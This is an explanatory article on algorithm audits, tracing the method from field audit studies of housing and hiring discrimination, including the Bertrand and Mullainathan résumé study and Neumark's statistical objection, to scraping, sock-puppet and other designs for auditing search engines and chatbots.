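# Algorithm audits by systematic querying: how scraping audits of AI systems are designed and what they can show

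## Audit studies of human discrimination

In an algorithm audit, a researcher studies a computer system without access to its code or data. The researcher sends the system many queries that vary in a planned way, records the responses, and infers from their pattern how the system behaves. Researchers have audited search engines, advertising systems and chatbots this way. A scraping audit is one in which a script sends the queries and records the responses without posing as a particular user.

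The method comes from the audit study, a field experiment that social scientists developed to measure discrimination by landlords and employers. Researchers send matched cases that differ in one trait, such as race, through a real decision process and compare the outcomes. In *AI Auditing*, their 2026 slides for a university course, Head and Metaxa place the shift from auditing people to auditing algorithms at around 2010. By then, audit studies had been in use for about seventy years, and economists and sociologists had already argued at length over what a gap between two groups can prove.

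### From one refusal to a test

If a letting agent tells a Black couple that an advertised flat has gone, that refusal alone does not show discrimination, because the agent may be telling the truth. Asking the agent does not help much. After the laws of the 1960s made discrimination illegal, people who discriminated had reason to hide it, and some may not have recognised it in themselves. Gaddis argues in *Audit Studies* (2018) that interviews and surveys capture what people report about their conduct rather than the conduct itself.

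Statistics on pay and employment have a different limitation. Employers see more of an applicant than any survey records, as Bertrand and Mullainathan pointed out in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* in 2004. A gap between Black and white workers with the same schooling and experience may therefore reflect differences missing from the data as well as discrimination. An audit study avoids this problem by inventing the applicants, so that the researcher controls what the employer learns about them.

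Activists used audits to study discrimination before academics did. In the 1940s, American campaigners began visiting housing providers to see whether they treated people of colour equally. Civil rights were not yet protected by statute, so civic groups and the researchers who worked with them had to rely on persuasion, and their main tool was figures on how often discrimination happened, as Vecchione, Barocas and Levy recount in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021). Some groups returned to the businesses they had tested to discuss the results.

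In 1965, the British Parliament outlawed racial discrimination in places such as restaurants, but not in jobs or housing. The Race Relations Board, which handled complaints under that law, pressed for a broader one. The Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, accepted the demand but asked for evidence that discrimination was prevalent, according to the London Review of Books' *Black and White Britain*. The Board and a committee on Commonwealth immigration then requested a survey (Hansard, the record of Parliament, 1967), which the research institute Political and Economic Planning carried out. William Daniel, who published the results as *Racial Discrimination in England* in 1968, doubted that interviews alone would convince people with strong views on either side, so his team added what they called situation tests.

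In tests of British employers before 1968, white English, Hungarian, and West Indian or Asian testers applied for jobs at the same firms. According to Heath (2019), *How ethnic minorities are still discriminated against in the UK job market*, 15 of the 40 English testers got an offer or an invitation to apply, compared with 10 of the 40 Hungarians and one of the 40 West Indians and Asians. Because the Hungarians were foreign but white, the tests could separate the effect of foreignness from that of colour, and the larger drop came with colour. The tests covered only firms that migrants had already accused of discriminating, so they could check complaints but could not give a rate for British employers in general, and Heath leaves them out of his comparison of 13 later experiments. They still helped persuade the government to extend the law against discrimination to jobs and housing in 1968.

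A year later two British researchers, Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke, ran a study without testers. They posted two applications in response to each of 128 advertisements for white-collar jobs, and took care that even the handwriting did not favour one applicant. Gaddis counts this as the first correspondence study, an audit study that uses written applications or messages instead of people appearing in person.

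In-person testing grew to a large scale in the United States. In 1977, the Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for 3,264 housing audits across 40 metropolitan areas, working with local fair-housing groups. Testers encountered discrimination against Black people in the housing agents said was available, the terms they offered and the questions they asked. A second round in 1989 comprised 3,800 audits. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, used the method to study hiring, with nearly 300 job applications by Hispanic and white pairs in 1989 and nearly 450 by Black and white pairs in 1990.

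Correspondence studies overtook in-person tests in the 2000s, as applications for jobs and housing moved to the internet. After 2010 researchers could run whole experiments by email or on a website, and they studied discrimination well beyond jobs and housing. In examples listed by Head and Metaxa, election officials were less likely to answer questions about voting when the email came from a Latino alias, and Airbnb hosts were 16% less likely to accept a guest with a Black-sounding name.

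### The parts of the design

Every audit study starts with matched applicants who are alike in whatever ought to count, such as schooling, experience or the ability to pay the rent. Usually the same employer or agent receives both applications in a pair. If researchers fear that two similar applications will arouse suspicion, they can send each employer only one, chosen at random, and compare results across employers.

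The researcher adds a signal to each of these cases, a cue that conveys the trait under study. The signal can be a face or an accent in person, but in a written application it is usually a name. The researcher should assign signals to cases at random, which matters more than matching the cases. No two different résumés are exactly equal, but over thousands of applications, random assignment pairs each set of names with strong and weak résumés about equally often. The researcher can then attribute a difference in results to the name.

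Audit studies examine real decisions, such as an employer filling an actual vacancy, rather than students' ratings of imaginary candidates in a laboratory. The outcome must be something that anyone can count, such as a telephone call, a viewing or a price, because testers' impressions of how warm or cold an agent was are hard to compare. The people making the decisions do not know that they are being tested, since an employer who suspected a test could treat both applicants alike, and the researcher would find no discrimination. This concealment means that the subjects never consented, which is the method's chief ethical difficulty.

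The basic estimate is the gap *p*₁ − *p*₂, where *p*₁ is the share of applications from the first group that succeed and *p*₂ is the share from the second. The researcher compares this gap with what chance alone could produce in a sample of that size. Many studies also give the ratio *p*₁/*p*₂. A ratio of 1.5 means that the second group must send three applications for every two from the first group to get the same number of replies. Both figures are averages over many decision-makers, so neither is enough to show that a particular one discriminated.

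### Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal

The best-known correspondence study follows this plan closely. In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs from the Sunday editions of the *Boston Globe* and the *Chicago Tribune*. They sent 4,870 résumés, nearly all by fax.

They based the résumés on real ones that job seekers had posted online. They removed names and contact details, then adapted Boston résumés for Chicago employers by substituting Chicago schools and employers, and did the reverse for Boston. They sorted the results into a lower-quality and a higher-quality pool. The better résumés had somewhat more experience, fewer gaps, and extras such as an honour, a certificate or an email address, but never so many that the applicant would seem overqualified. They normally sent four résumés in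 response to each advertisement, two from each pool, and randomly gave one of each pair a Black-sounding name.

The names came from the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979. The researchers chose names whose frequency differed most between Black and white babies. For each name, they then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with that name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but which many people did not identify as Black. Whether the remaining names also signal class is disputed. Each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality had its own telephone number and voicemail box, and nearly all the data came from the messages employers left.

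| Résumés | Callbacks, white names | Callbacks, Black names | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.20 |
| Lower quality | 8.50% | 6.19% | 2.31 |
| Higher quality | 10.79% | 6.70% | 4.09 |
| Women, administrative jobs | 10.46% | 6.55% | 3.91 |
| Women, sales jobs | 8.37% | 6.83% | 1.54 |
| Men | 8.87% | 5.83% | 3.04 |

Each race had 2,435 résumés, so the top line amounts to about 235 callbacks for white names and 157 for Black names. Chance would typically shift the difference in callback rates by about 0.8 percentage points, and the gap is four times as large. For women in sales jobs, the gap could easily be due to chance because there were far fewer résumés. An extra year of work experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so a white name raised it about as much as eight extra years of experience.

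The ratio of 9.65 to 6.45 is 1.5, so white names got 50% more callbacks, the figure for which the study is famous. This also means that Black names got a third fewer callbacks than white names. The two figures are easy to confuse, and Vecchione and her colleagues do so when they write that Black applicants were about 50% less likely to hear back.

The same data also show why a single refusal proves little. In 83% of cases nobody got a callback. Employers favoured the white names in 111 cases and the Black names in 46. One of those 46 cases, seen alone, would have suggested that the employer preferred Black applicants, and even one of the 111 could have been chance, so the evidence of discrimination is the imbalance between the two counts.

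Better résumés raised the callback rate by 2.3 percentage points for white names but only 0.5 points for Black names. Federal contractors, large firms and firms that advertised themselves as equal opportunity employers treated applicants with Black names no better than other employers did.

Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged several limits of their study. They counted invitations to interview, not jobs or wages. Some employers may have missed the name or not read it as Black, which would make the measured gap too small. The study also covered only jobs advertised in newspapers, so it could not measure discrimination in hiring through friends and relatives.

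### Testers in person and applicants on paper

Bertrand and Mullainathan used paper résumés partly because in-person testers had proved hard to match. Researchers who ran in-person tests matched their testers on height, weight, age, dialect, dress and even hairstyle, and trained them for days to interview alike, but two people still differ in many ways that an employer may notice. Because testers are expensive, a study could afford only a few pairs, so one badly matched pair could determine the overall result. The pairs in such studies often did produce significantly different results from one another.

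The testers also knew the purpose of the study. In the Urban Institute's hiring tests, the first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination. A tester who expects a cold reception may unintentionally bring it about by being a little stiffer in the interview, and the risk is greater because the tester does not actually want the job. Sending written résumés instead of testers almost eliminates this source of bias. Researchers randomly assign one of two names to the same résumé, whose content does not change with anyone's expectations, and anyone can check afterwards whether the random assignment worked. Résumés are also cheap enough to send by the thousand.

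Correspondence studies miss most of the hiring process because they end at the callback. The Urban Institute's in-person testers could report whether an employer took their application, how long they waited, how the interview went, whether they got the job, and whether the employer steered them towards a worse one. Vecchione and her colleagues call the part that correspondence studies cover a "thin slice" of the process. They cite a review by Lincoln Quillian and others of more than 100 audit studies of hiring, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. Those 13 found substantial further discrimination after the callback. Correspondence studies also can't test hiring for much manual work, because applicants have to apply in person. A practical argument for stopping at the callback is that reading one more résumé takes an employer a minute or two, whereas interviewing a tester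 may deprive a genuine candidate of the slot.

Résumé audits are clearly better than in-person audits for testing whether race alters a decision. They probably underestimate how much discrimination a job seeker meets from start to finish, and correcting that requires other kinds of evidence rather than more résumés.

### The objection from unseen traits

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a problem that better matching cannot fix. Researchers mostly ignored it for years. Neumark set out the argument in full and offered a reply in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012).

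Employers call back applicants who seem to clear a certain bar. They judge this partly from the résumé and partly by guessing at traits it leaves out, such as reliability or quickness. Suppose employers believe that Black and white applicants are equal on average in these unseen traits, but that white applicants vary more. If a researcher sends out modest résumés that fall short of the bar, only applicants with exceptional unseen traits would be worth calling, and employers expect to find more of them among white applicants. White names then get more callbacks, even though employers think the two groups are equally good on average. With very strong résumés, the preference reverses, because only applicants with very poor unseen traits would fall below the bar, and employers expect to find fewer of them among Black applicants.

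In symbols, let *m* be the margin by which the résumé clears the bar, negative if it falls short. Let γ be the penalty that employers put on Black applicants, zero if there is none and negative if there is one. Let σ_W and σ_B be the spread (the standard deviation) of unseen traits among white and Black applicants. If those traits follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the chances of a callback are

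white applicant: Φ( *m* / σ_W )

Black applicant: Φ( (*m* + γ) / σ_B )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. Take a résumé one unit below the bar, no penalty, and spreads of 1.5 for white applicants and 1 for Black ones. The callback rates come out at 25% and 16%, a false gap about as lopsided as the one Bertrand and Mullainathan measured. Raise the résumé to one unit above the bar and they become 75% and 84%, so that the employer now seems to favour Black applicants. A real penalty can vanish as well. Swap the two spreads, put the résumé back below the bar and set γ at −0.5, and both groups get callbacks 16% of the time.

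Employers called applicants with white names more often because of the names, but the gap may not measure the penalty Black applicants would face in the ordinary job market. Part of it might come from sending out résumés bunched at one level of quality, whereas real applicants vary more. Neumark considers that part an artefact of the experiment and adds that, as far as he knows, legal writing does not treat assumptions about the spread of productivity within a group as discrimination. But an employer who rejects a Black applicant because he assumes Black applicants are less productive on average breaks the law, as does one who rejects the applicant out of dislike. A correspondence study detects both kinds of discrimination but cannot distinguish them.

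Neumark's reply relies on the fact that visible qualifications have less influence on who gets a callback when unseen traits vary more. If a qualification is worth β to the employer, it shifts the quantity inside Φ by β/σ_W for a white applicant and by β/σ_B for a Black applicant. A researcher who sends résumés of differing quality can estimate both shifts from the callbacks. Dividing the first by the second cancels β and leaves σ_B/σ_W, the ratio of the spreads, from which the researcher can work out the penalty γ.

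Bertrand and Mullainathan had varied résumé quality for other reasons, so their data allowed the calculation. Good qualifications raised callbacks less for Black names, which on this model implies a wider spread among Black applicants. Neumark estimated that spread at 1.15 to 1.37 times the white one, depending on which résumés and control variables he used. With low-quality résumés, a wider spread would have helped the Black names. An ordinary analysis put the race gap at 3.0 points. Neumark's put the penalty itself at 5.4 to 8.6 points, partly offset by 2.8 to 6.2 points from the difference in spread. The true discrimination may therefore have been worse than the famous figure suggests. However, the ratio of spreads was not statistically distinguishable from 1, and the standard error on the penalty was about 4 points. The estimates don't support the suspicion that the original gap was spurious,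 but they are too imprecise to treat 8.6 as the real number.

The calculation also assumes that employers hire by a bar of the kind described, that the unseen traits follow a particular distribution (here, the normal one), and that at least some qualifications are worth the same to an employer whatever the applicant's race. The last assumption is the most worrying. If employers give less weight to an academic honour because the applicant is named Lakisha, that is itself discrimination, but the method will count it as a difference in the spread of unseen traits. Neumark concedes that he cannot rule this out, but he can partly test for it. A difference in spread alone should weaken the effect of every qualification by the same proportion, and the data did not contradict that, although the fit was poor in some versions of the analysis. Using only the qualifications that fitted best changed the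 estimates little. When he simulated a case in which the assumption failed, the method got the direction of the penalty right but its size wrong.

Researchers planning a new study can take this precaution with almost no extra work by sending out résumés that deliberately differ in quality. Most earlier researchers avoided this because they wanted their applicants to be equal.

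## Algorithm audits and where scraping fits among their designs

Landlords and employers who discriminated after the 1960s had reason to hide it, but American Airlines publicly defended putting its own flights first in its booking system, SABRE. The airline developed SABRE with IBM and launched it in 1960. Before then, call-centre clerks reserved seats by hand, and a booking could take three hours. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States could book a seat on most airlines within minutes from a SABRE terminal.

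American's staff noticed that people using the system tended to choose the first flight on the screen, even when a better one was further down. They began exploiting this and called the work "screen science". A ranking rule can look neutral and still favour the company that wrote it. For instance, a rule that lists nonstop flights first favours American on routes where only American flies nonstop. The favouritism later became cruder. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts that travel agents and rival airlines often found an American flight at the top of the list that was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives.

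One such screen proved little, just as one refusal by a letting agent does. The rival airlines noticed that flights were consistently missing from the results and compiled data on the pattern. In the Penn Engineering interview *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaë Metaxa calls this one of the earliest known audits of an AI system.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US air travel, and the Justice Department opened antitrust investigations. Robert Crandall, American's president, testified that the preferential display of its flights was "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system in the first place". (Sandvig and his colleagues write that he said this to Congress. HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), a book review, says he told the Board in 1983.) In 1984 the Board banned what it termed "display bias" and required operators of booking systems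 to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used to order flights and how much weight they gave to each.

### What makes a study an algorithm audit

*Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) defines an algorithm audit as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output to draw conclusions about its hidden workings and its possible effects on the world. This survey of the method shares its title and two authors with the 2014 paper. Several of the same people later co-wrote *Auditing AI* (2026), an open-access book by a group of eleven that calls itself the Marquand House Collective.

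Metaxa and colleagues open their survey with a case from 2012. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, searched Google for her own name and saw an advertisement suggesting she might have been arrested. She had no arrest record, and when she paid the advertiser's fee, she found none in its files. A search for a colleague's name brought up an advertisement from the same company that did not mention arrest. Sweeney then collected the advertisements Google showed for more than 2,000 names of real people, some likely to belong to Black people and others to white people. Advertisements suggesting an arrest were up to 25% more likely to appear with the Black names.

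Companies constantly test their own systems, but most of that testing is not auditing. In an A/B test, a company studies how users behave by showing two versions of a page to different groups and checking which gets more clicks or sales. An auditor studies the system itself, and usually relies on theory to work out what its outputs mean for the people who see them. Auditors who do experiment on people usually pay them and ask for their consent, whereas the subjects of an A/B test seldom know they are in one.

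Software engineers also write test suites, which are lists of cases that a program either passes or fails. Sweeney's finding could not be written as one of these cases, because an advertisement about arrest records could appear for any name without being an error. The fault lies in the difference between how often the advertisements appeared for the two groups of names, which a researcher can see only by adding up many searches.

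Benchmarks are harder to separate from audits. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers score AI models, usually to compare one model with another. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes research that examines a model in a controlled setting from research on models built into services that people use. The distinction matters because a company may add search tools, filters and hidden instructions to its model, and the public uses the combined system.

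Still, an audit can look much like a benchmark. Metaxa's group asked chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude many questions about abortion law, and marked thousands of answers against the law of each American state. A benchmark would typically have reported the average score. The auditors wanted to know who received the wrong answers, and found that accuracy was much lower in the states that restrict abortion most. The same questions and marking scheme could be used for a benchmark, but this study is an audit because it compares states and is concerned with the people who live in them.

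In a financial audit, the company must hand over its records, and the auditor checks them against agreed accounting rules. Algorithm auditors have a much harder time getting evidence because they usually work without the company's cooperation, and sometimes without its knowledge. They also lack agreed rules to check against. Sandvig and his colleagues pointed out in 2014 that there was no consensus or "accounting standard" for how algorithms should behave, so an auditor may measure a gap precisely without settling whether it is acceptable.

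The European Union has since made some algorithm audits more like financial audits. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the Union to undergo an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to their systems. The auditors check whether the company has met its legal duties. They may query its algorithms as an outside researcher would, but they can also ask for documents and test internal systems.

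### From many landlords to one platform

Sandvig and his colleagues proposed using audit studies on online platforms and saw that the design would have to change. The housing audits of the 1970s estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, and no particular landlord mattered much to the result. Online, a single company may handle nearly all the traffic. Google's share of searches reached 98% in some countries at the time, so an audit of "all search engines" there would in practice have been an audit of Google. Each platform also has its own interface and rules for opening an account, which makes it hard to send the same test to many of them.

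A correspondence study yields only an average over many employers, but a script can send ten thousand queries to the same search engine. If the results for two groups of queries differ by more than chance would produce, the auditor has evidence about that search engine in particular. The finding does not extend to other search engines, or necessarily to the same one after its engineers change it.

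Software also has to replace the human testers, because a few research assistants at keyboards could not produce enough data. Sandvig and his colleagues expected that harmful behaviour in an algorithm would be impossible to detect without many tests, especially when researchers do not yet know which groups it affects and have to vary several things at once. Sweeney began her searches by hand, but auditors now often have to build a program for the platform they want to study.

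Finally, an algorithm auditor faces an opponent in the platform, which has lawyers, engineers and a reputation to protect. By contrast, a thousand landlords in a housing study had no common interest in discrediting the study. Sandvig and his colleagues expected algorithm audits to resemble investigative reporting or a prosecution more than a survey, and they expected guilty companies to resist hardest.

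In one of their examples, Benjamin Edelman found signs in 2010 that Google had written fixed rules placing its own services at the top of some results, although the company had said it would never do so. In his searches, Google Health always came first for health-related terms. After some publicity, Google changed its algorithm and the effect disappeared. People looking up a symptom might have been just as happy with Google Health as with a rival site, so few would have complained. The harm fell on competitors, as it had with SABRE.

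### Five ways to audit a platform

Sandvig and his colleagues described five designs, which differ mainly in who deals with the platform and what the researcher gets to see.

| Design | Who deals with the platform | What reaches the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Nobody needs to query it | The program, or a description of it |
| Noninvasive user audit | Ordinary users, doing what they would do anyway | Their survey answers or saved results |
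| Scraping audit | The researcher's script, sending queries or page requests | The platform's responses |
| Sock puppet audit | Programs that impersonate users | What the platform shows each invented user |
| Crowdsourced audit | Hired people or volunteers, following instructions | The results they save and pass on |

The 1984 rule on booking systems made something like a code audit possible, because anyone could ask how SABRE ranked flights. Researchers can learn from code what a system is designed to achieve and which information it uses. But most companies treat their algorithms as trade secrets, and publishing them can help spammers. The discussion site Reddit released most of its code but withheld a part that protects its voting system from automated abuse. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale suggested that trusted experts could inspect such code in confidence.

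Reading a large system's code may not reveal much about what it does, even with full access. A programmer is unlikely to write a line telling the computer to discriminate against people who are not white, so the discrimination may appear only when the code runs on particular data. When Reddit published its ranking formula, expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did, and some tried to settle the matter by feeding data into it and looking at the results.

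Code audits work better on small systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), a guide for regulators, gives the example of software for matching DNA in criminal cases. Computer scientists who read the software's code found an undisclosed function that discarded data and could wrongly include people whose DNA did not match the sample. An outsider who only sent in samples could have noticed odd results but would have struggled to find the reason.

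A noninvasive user audit shows what real people receive in ordinary life, which no invented query can do. Its weakness is that the researcher changes nothing, so causes are hard to identify. If poorer users get worse search results, the cause may be their income, their location, or differences in what they search for. The researcher also has to recruit enough people from every group of interest. If the study relies on questionnaires, faulty memory and the wish to give a respectable answer distort the results. Sandvig and his colleagues cite error rates as high as 50% in people's reports of their own behavior.

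Recording software avoids relying on participants' memory. The Markup, a news organisation, asked a panel of people to install a custom browser that collected data from their Facebook and YouTube accounts. Vecchione and colleagues class this project, Citizen Browser, as a noninvasive user audit, while the Ada Lovelace Institute calls it crowdsourced. "Noninvasive user audit" fits the original definitions better, because the panel members used their accounts as themselves and did not carry out set tasks.

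Scraping is the most direct design. In 2014 a journalist at *The Atlantic* used a script to request one Netflix page after another and found that the company sorted its films into 76,897 small genres, including "Critically-acclaimed Emotional Underdog Movies". The script did not behave like a subscriber, which Sandvig and his colleagues treat as the defining feature of a scraping audit. A scraper may use an API (an interface for programs rather than people), send queries that no user would send, or send queries faster than any user could.

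Scraping suits material that anyone can see, such as search results, listings and prices. It can reveal how often something appears, in what order, and whether the results for one term differ from those for another. It is weak at detecting personalisation, meaning changes in output based on the user's apparent identity, because a script that looks the same to the platform each time will miss whatever depends on the user's history. A small change in layout can also stop a scraper that reads web pages from working. Finally, the script records only the output of the platform as a whole, so if harmful posts appear in the results, the researcher cannot tell whether the recommendation algorithm, the automatic moderation or a human reviewer is at fault.

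Sock puppets are most like the testers in a housing audit. Each is a program with an invented identity, and the researcher can make two of them alike except in one trait. They can reach parts of a platform open only to account holders, and they can take on traits that real people may not want to discuss, such as poverty or HIV infection. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) describes a 2020 audit in which puppets built to resemble white users saw more advertisements for housing, while those resembling African Americans saw more for predatory rent-to-own schemes.

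A puppet's usefulness, however, depends on how well it passes for a real user, and even a convincing one only roughly approximates a person with years of real activity. Puppets also put false information into the platform, and enough of them might change the behaviour of the algorithm under study. Sandvig and his colleagues thought this unlikely on very large platforms, but they listed as an open question how much false data an audit would need and how much a platform could absorb without being affected.

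A crowdsourced audit uses people instead of puppets. Researchers might pay people around the world to run the same searches and save the results, which would vary the location without anyone faking it. Sandvig and his colleagues considered this the most promising of the five designs, partly because they thought American computer-crime law was a greater threat to the use of scripts than to the use of paid people. The main weakness is cost. Volunteers are cheaper, and they can pretend to have interests or traits that are not their own, but then they give the platform false data, as puppets do.

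Users had already organised something similar without calling it an audit. Customers of Priceline, a site where travellers bid for hotel rooms, reported their bids on a separate site and noted which ones succeeded. From the pooled reports, some concluded that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as advice was probably false, which a single customer could not have worked out from a rejected bid.

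### Later additions to the list

Bandy's review of 62 audits includes a design he calls the carrier puppet. It works like a sock puppet, except that its actions affect the real system and may carry over to real users. He applies the label to two studies of advertising on Facebook. In one, by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, an advertisement for careers in science and technology reached fewer women than men, even though the targeting was gender-neutral. To observe this, the researchers had to place an actual advertisement, because an ordinary sock puppet could have shown only what one invented woman saw, not how the platform distributed the advertisement among the women who use it.

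The category is useful when the question concerns advertisers, sellers or others who act on users through a platform, but its boundaries are less clear. Bandy codes *Gender Shades* as a direct scrape and its follow-up as a carrier puppet, although both audits tested commercial face-analysis software on images of faces.

Bandy uses "direct scrape" to mean collecting data through an API or by any other systematic query. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats API audits separately, as a sixth method. An API returns machine-readable data, so a change in page layout does not disrupt collection. However, the platform decides what the API offers and to whom, and the API's data may differ from what the public site shows. A regulator could order a company to build an API for internal systems, such as the one that recommends posts, and then examine that system separately from the rest of the platform.

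Separating API audits from scraping audits makes sense for a regulator planning an inspection, but it matters less for the logic of an audit. In both, a script sends a request, records the response and compares it with others, and the same comparison supports the same conclusion. It is simpler to treat the API audit as a kind of scraping audit and to state which interface the researcher used.

Panigutti and her colleagues, who work mostly at the European Commission's research centre, stopped sorting audits by how they collect data. They argue that earlier lists suited a time when the main difficulty was getting any data at all. The Digital Services Act gives researchers new rights to request data from platforms and has created public databases of advertisements and moderation decisions. A researcher may now be able to carry out a well-planned audit with scraped data, data from the company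 or both. Starting from about 300 studies, they arrived at four types of audit defined by purpose.

A risk-uncovering study looks into a harm nobody had identified before. It often begins by accident, as when users of Booking.com noticed that the site seemed to inflate low review scores and submitted different scores to test it. A reverse engineering study aims to find out which inputs drive a system. Researchers studying TikTok, for example, created pairs of matching profiles, varied one kind of behaviour at a time, and found that following an account influenced recommendations most. In an interface design study, experts examine how buttons, menus and layouts steer users. A risk-measuring study estimates how much an algorithm contributes to a known harm.

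A scraping script could serve any of these purposes except perhaps the study of interfaces, which relies on expert judgement. The classification by purpose therefore complements the older one, and it is a better guide to planning research, since discovering a risk leads naturally to studying its causes and then its size. But readers cannot judge from an audit's purpose alone how far to trust a claim about cause, because Panigutti and her colleagues allow a risk-measuring study to be either an experiment or an analysis of past data, which differ greatly in the strength of their evidence.

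### Whether a scraping audit can be an experiment

Sandvig and his colleagues wrote that scraping involves "no randomization or manipulation" and so has the same difficulty establishing causation as a survey of users. The Ada Lovelace Institute also calls scraping audits inherently more observational than sock puppet audits and unsuited to investigating causation. If they are right, the main design in most work on search engines and chatbots cannot establish causation as correspondence studies do.

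Their claim is true of the Netflix example, in which the journalist only listed what was there, and of a study the Institute describes, in which researchers scraped the profiles of workers on TaskRabbit and Fiverr, two sites where people hire help for small jobs. The researchers tested whether workers' race and gender were related to their position in the search results. They could not vary a worker's race while keeping the same reviews, skills and home address. They also could not obtain the workers' locations. If a site ranks workers partly by distance and the city is segregated, workers of one race may appear lower on the page because of where they live. The researchers could report a correlation, but they could not rule out explanations that depended on data they lacked.

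Sweeney, by contrast, could set the attribute under study through the names she entered. Google's advertisements changed with those names. Bandy codes her study as a direct scrape, and Metaxa and her colleagues use it as their model of an algorithm audit. Because she used the names of real people, the full names may have differed in more than the race they suggested. Bertrand and Mullainathan faced a similar question about their choice of names, and their study is still accepted as an experiment.

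A script can go further than either study. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot that scores job applicants favours one name over another. The script takes 500 résumés and submits each of them twice, under name *a* and under name *b*, with every other word unchanged. If *f*(*x*, *s*) is the score that the chatbot gives to résumé *x* under name *s*, the average effect of the name is

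*D* = (1/*n*) Σ [ *f*(*x*ᵢ, *a*) − *f*(*x*ᵢ, *b*) ]

where *n* is the number of résumés, here 500, and the sum runs over all of them. This is a manipulation in the full sense, because the researcher sets the name and nothing else in the query varies.

In a study of human employers, the researcher can never observe both terms in the brackets. An employer who has judged a résumé under one name cannot judge it afresh under another, and would probably notice the copy, so correspondence studies have to rely on random assignment. If a chatbot retains nothing between queries, the researcher can have it evaluate the same résumé under both names. The two applicants then have identical qualifications, so the researcher doesn't need random assignment to balance them.

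Randomisation still has a smaller role in setting the order of the queries. If the script always sends name *a* in the morning and name *b* in the afternoon, and the company updates its model at noon, the update will look like an effect of the name. A random order prevents this. Many chatbots also give different answers to the same question, so the researcher has to send identical queries again, in repeat runs, to learn how large a difference can arise by chance.

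Scraping can be part of an experiment or an observational study, so readers have to check whether the researcher set the attribute being tested, such as a name, or found it in the data. If the researcher set the name, the audit can support the claim that the name caused the difference in output. Showing why the system responds to the name, and whether it is responding to race or to something else the name suggests, requires further evidence.

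### Three borderline cases

Scraping is harder to distinguish from sock puppets when the audited system is a chatbot than when users are defined by their accounts. This is because a chatbot responds to whatever is in the conversation, and a script can include many details about a supposed user in a single message.

Suppose a script asks a chatbot what salary to request for a certain job, and half the queries include the sentence "I am a Black woman". It is more sensible to treat that sentence as a signal, like the name on a résumé, than to call this a sock puppet audit, because the script uses no invented account or past and the description fits millions of people. Sandvig and his colleagues define sock puppets broadly enough to include "programmatically-constructed traffic" as well as false accounts, so on a strict reading a script posing as a person would qualify. But that reading would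 also cover every question with a personal detail in it, including one from a person who mentions the state she lives in while asking about abortion law, and very few chatbot audits would then count as scraping.

An invented chat history can turn a scraping audit into a sock puppet audit. With many chatbot APIs, the program sends the whole conversation again with each request, so a researcher can write earlier exchanges that never took place, including replies that the chatbot never gave. The study is still a scraping audit if those exchanges only supply a document for the chatbot to summarise. But if they gradually build up a person, with a neighbourhood, a church and money worries, and the researcher wants to see how the chatbot treats that person, the program is impersonating a user and the study is a sock puppet audit, even though no account exists.

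A researcher who invents a conversation history has more control than one who runs sock-puppet accounts on a social network. Every conversation can start from exactly the same history, whereas two accounts begin to differ as soon as the platform shows them different things. But as with sock puppets, the imitation may be unrealistic, since a history written in an afternoon may not resemble what a real user would have said over several months.

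The hardest case to classify is a logged-in account on a chatbot that stores facts about its user between conversations. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that scraping studies are often run without regard to whether anyone is logged in, and that some use a single account, such as the researcher's own. It warns that people often draw conclusions about personalisation from studies that did not try to imitate users. A study that runs a script through the researcher's personal account with memory switched on is still a scraping audit, but a poorly controlled one, because the answers may reflect the researcher's past questions. If the researcher instead opens new accounts and has the chatbot store details about invented people, the study is a sock puppet audit.

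Memory also removes the advantage of sending the same résumé twice. After the researcher uses an account to ask about an applicant with one name, the chatbot may carry information over to the next query, much as an employer would remember the first copy. The researcher can clear the memory between queries if the platform allows it and the clearing works. Otherwise, the researcher must use each account for only one condition, assign accounts to conditions at random, and compare the groups, as in a correspondence study.

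### The dispute over the word "audit"

Vecchione and her colleagues object that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit. They point out that an audit study in the social sciences is by definition an experiment, whereas in many algorithm audits the researcher changes nothing. Some only record outputs, some inspect code, and some simply measure accuracy. Others have aims unrelated to discrimination, such as discovering how a system works or whether a news feed is politically balanced.

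Vecchione and her colleagues have a practical concern about calling all of these projects audits. The long debate about audit studies of employers produced lessons about matching, signals and hidden differences between groups, but those lessons apply to only some of the projects. When the same word covers them all, readers may trust a table of scraped results as much as a controlled experiment. Vecchione and her colleagues do not deny that the other kinds of work are worthwhile, but they limit their discussion to discrimination audits because they find it hard to compare methods until the purpose is clear.

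Sandvig and his colleagues anticipated part of this complaint. They admitted that some of their five designs were far from field experiments and that calling them audits stretched the term. They kept the word because its ordinary meaning, an inspection of something important, fitted what they wanted to encourage, and because some of the designs also borrow from financial auditing.

Bandy's definition is wider still and covers any empirical study that investigates a public algorithmic system for potentially problematic behaviour. He includes systems that distort information, exploit people's data or make mistaken judgements. Discrimination was the main subject of only 21 of the 62 studies he reviewed. The book *Auditing AI* also has a broad scope. According to HASTAC, one of its main examples is a formula for deciding which patients should receive kidney transplants first, where auditors measured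 disparities by age, gender, geography and race.

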